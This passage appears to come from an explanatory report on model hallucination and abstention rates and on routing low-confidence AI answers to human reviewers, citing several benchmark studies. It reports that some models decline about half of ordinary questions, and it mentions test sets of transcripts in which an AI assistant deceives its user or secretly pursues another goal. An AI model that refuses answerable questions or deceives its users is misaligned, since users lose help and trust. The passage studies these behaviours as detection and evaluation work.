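| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% |

Fable answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but it usually guesses when it lacks the answer. About 24% of its answers are wrong, compared with 7% of Carbon's (counting partly right answers as unanswered). If a reviewer could always supply the right answer, Carbon would be cheaper for any company that loses more from a wrong answer than about 1.5 times the cost of a review.

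A low hallucination rate alone isn't a reason to choose a model. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the new version, at 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, which implies that it got no more than about half the questions right. On the first version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, presumably because it declined to answer almost every question. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, which seems to confuse the net score with the hallucination rate.

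Some models also abstain too often to be useful. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, GPT-5-mini declined 49.7% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4%. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks about things that don't exist, so the right response is to say so or abstain. Models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. Part of the difference in how often models abstain is therefore a general reluctance to answer, which works like a higher threshold and doesn't mean that a model is better at recognising what it doesn't know.

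### A test of routing on nine kinds of task

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine sources to test whether people can correct a model's errors. The set included expert-level exam questions, reasoning puzzles, factual questions and questions about long texts. Three of the sources, Hidden Agenda, SHADE-Arena and Web of Lies, consisted of transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user or secretly pursuing another goal, and the task was to say whether its behaviour was suspicious.

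GPT-5-mini answered every question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The answer it gave most often counted as its final answer, and its confidence in that answer was the average across the replies that gave it. Three to five people from a pool of 420 recruited online also answered each question and rated their own confidence. They could search the web.

The researchers left SimpleQA Verified out of the routing test because the model got 98.3% of it right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to recalibrate both kinds of confidence and set the thresholds, then tested them on the other 952. The figures for people come from majority votes.

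| Source | Test questions | People | GPT-5-mini | With routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| QuALITY (long texts) | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
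| SHADE-Arena | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The improvement from 68.9% to 69.3% amounts to four questions, three from FACTS Search and one from GPQA Diamond. The two rules that achieved it used people's confidence as well as the model's. A simpler rule that used only the model's confidence gained three questions. The researchers estimate that a study of this size would have only about a 5% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points, so the result is compatible with no gain or with one somewhat larger than 0.4 points.

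Human review could have raised accuracy only modestly. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the items. Since the model was wrong on about 31%, people could have corrected fewer than three in ten of its errors. Software that sent them every item they could correct would have raised accuracy from about 69% to about 78%.

On the three deception sets, the model's confidence was little help in predicting its errors. None of the 39 versions of the confidence signal that the researchers tried had an AUROC much above 0.50, and in SHADE-Arena the model remained confident despite being wrong about 40% of the time. On 191 questions from all eight sources, the best version reached 0.81, but the sources differ greatly in difficulty, so the signal may have been distinguishing hard sources from easy ones. The signal also ranks questions by how likely the model is to be wrong, and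 many of the questions it gets wrong are just as hard for people. Low confidence on a question from Humanity's Last Exam is a good reason to doubt the answer, but sending it to a reviewer who would get 12.5% of such questions right is unlikely to help.

### Helping people with the doubtful cases

Xu and colleagues then tried to help people answer the questions on which the model was least confident, roughly the bottom tenth from each source. New participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before answering. On the 122 low-confidence test questions, the accuracy of individual answers rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

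Most of the improvement came from people adopting right answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on the others, though the 5.3-point rise could easily be due to chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right. With majority votes, the improvement was smaller, from 35.2% to 38.5%, and people got one more question right than the model did.

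In another version, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, and people answered those on which its confidence was below 80%. This seemed to help with facts and long texts, though every source except BIG-Bench had at most 20 such questions. It failed completely on the deception sets. For example, given a conversation about gardening, the model wrote subquestions about gardening, and nobody was asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

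### Where routing worked

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a clear benefit on a single task. They had an AI fact-checker with a search engine judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users, 50 times each. Its confidence in a sentence was the share of valid judgments that agreed with the majority. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while the majority vote of online participants working without AI help was right on 80.6%.

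When people decided the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The AI was right on 60.5% of those sentences, and people were right on 71.3%. The formula from the start of this section gives the same gain of 1.6 points (280/1,918 × 10.8 points). The gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they tested it on, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

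They also tested nine ways of helping the reviewers, and only one significantly improved accuracy on these sentences. It showed reviewers the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning, verdict or confidence. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right and didn't fall when the verdict was wrong. Showing the reasoning and verdict as well helped more when the AI was right, but it also led reviewers to repeat the AI's mistakes, much as in the overreliance experiments in the previous section.

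Routing reached 91.3% with this help and majority votes. Practice may explain part of the increase, because these participants came from a pool that had already been doing such tasks. In a later round, unassisted people had improved so much that routing to them reached 90.3%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference in that round, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made people less accurate.

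The next table compares the two studies on the cases where the AI was least confident, using majority votes. For Xu and colleagues, the last column shows the result if people had decided all 122 cases.

| Doubtful cases | AI's accuracy | People's accuracy | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, no help | 60.5% | 71.3% | +1.6 points |
| Jain and colleagues, with quotations | 60.5% | 84.5% | +3.6 points |
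| Xu and colleagues, no help | 37.7% | 35.2% | −0.3 points |
| Xu and colleagues, with two suggestions | 37.7% | 38.5% | +0.1 points |

Routing therefore needs a signal that finds the model's errors and reviewers who can correct them. Both conditions held in the study by Jain and colleagues. In the other study, the signal failed to find errors on the deception sets, and on most of the remaining sets the reviewers were no better than the model even when it was unsure. The exception was FACTS Search, the task most like the one Jain and colleagues used, where people were right on 45% of the 20 questions the model was unsure about and the model on 30%. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with Jain and colleagues' finding, and FACTS Search accounted for most of the small overall gain.

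Both studies used paid online participants rather than the staff of a working service. Specialists might do much better on the science questions, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital or company can run a small trial to find out whether routing low-confidence cases to its own reviewers will help. It needs to measure the reviewers' accuracy as well as the model's on the same cases, because the model's accuracy alone doesn't show whether the reviewers would do better.

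### Errors that nobody reviews

Under Signal B, reviewers see 80 of the 100 errors. The other 20 go out to users with 97.5% confidence, and the company has no record of them. Reviewers can't find these errors by checking more carefully, because they see only cases from the lower-confidence group. If accuracy in the higher-confidence group dropped to 90%, reviewers would still receive 200 cases per 1,000 and still find about 80 errors.

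Letting the model answer fewer cases doesn't solve the problem if the model is confident in its wrong answers, as with mistakes it repeats every time or the failed coding attempts to which it had given a high chance of success.

The company therefore has to check some confident answers at random. If it draws 100 from B's upper group, it should find two or three errors. Seven or more would be a strong warning, because that happens only about 1% of the time at an error rate of 2.5% but 88% of the time at 10%. Smaller samples provide little information. Even with the signal unchanged, a sample of 20 would contain no errors 60% of the time.

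Random checks also provide the answers marked right or wrong that recalibration and conformal methods need. If a company marks only the answers it sends to reviewers, it has no data on the more confident answers that skip review, and a threshold chosen from the reviewed answers carries no guarantee for the others.

Reviewers who audit confident answers have to be very accurate. Suppose a reviewer judges 90% of answers correctly, whether the answer is right or wrong. Among 100 confident answers, they would flag about 12 as wrong, and only two of those would be real errors. Auditing confident answers therefore requires better reviewers than checking doubtful ones does, or a second opinion on every answer the first reviewer rejects.
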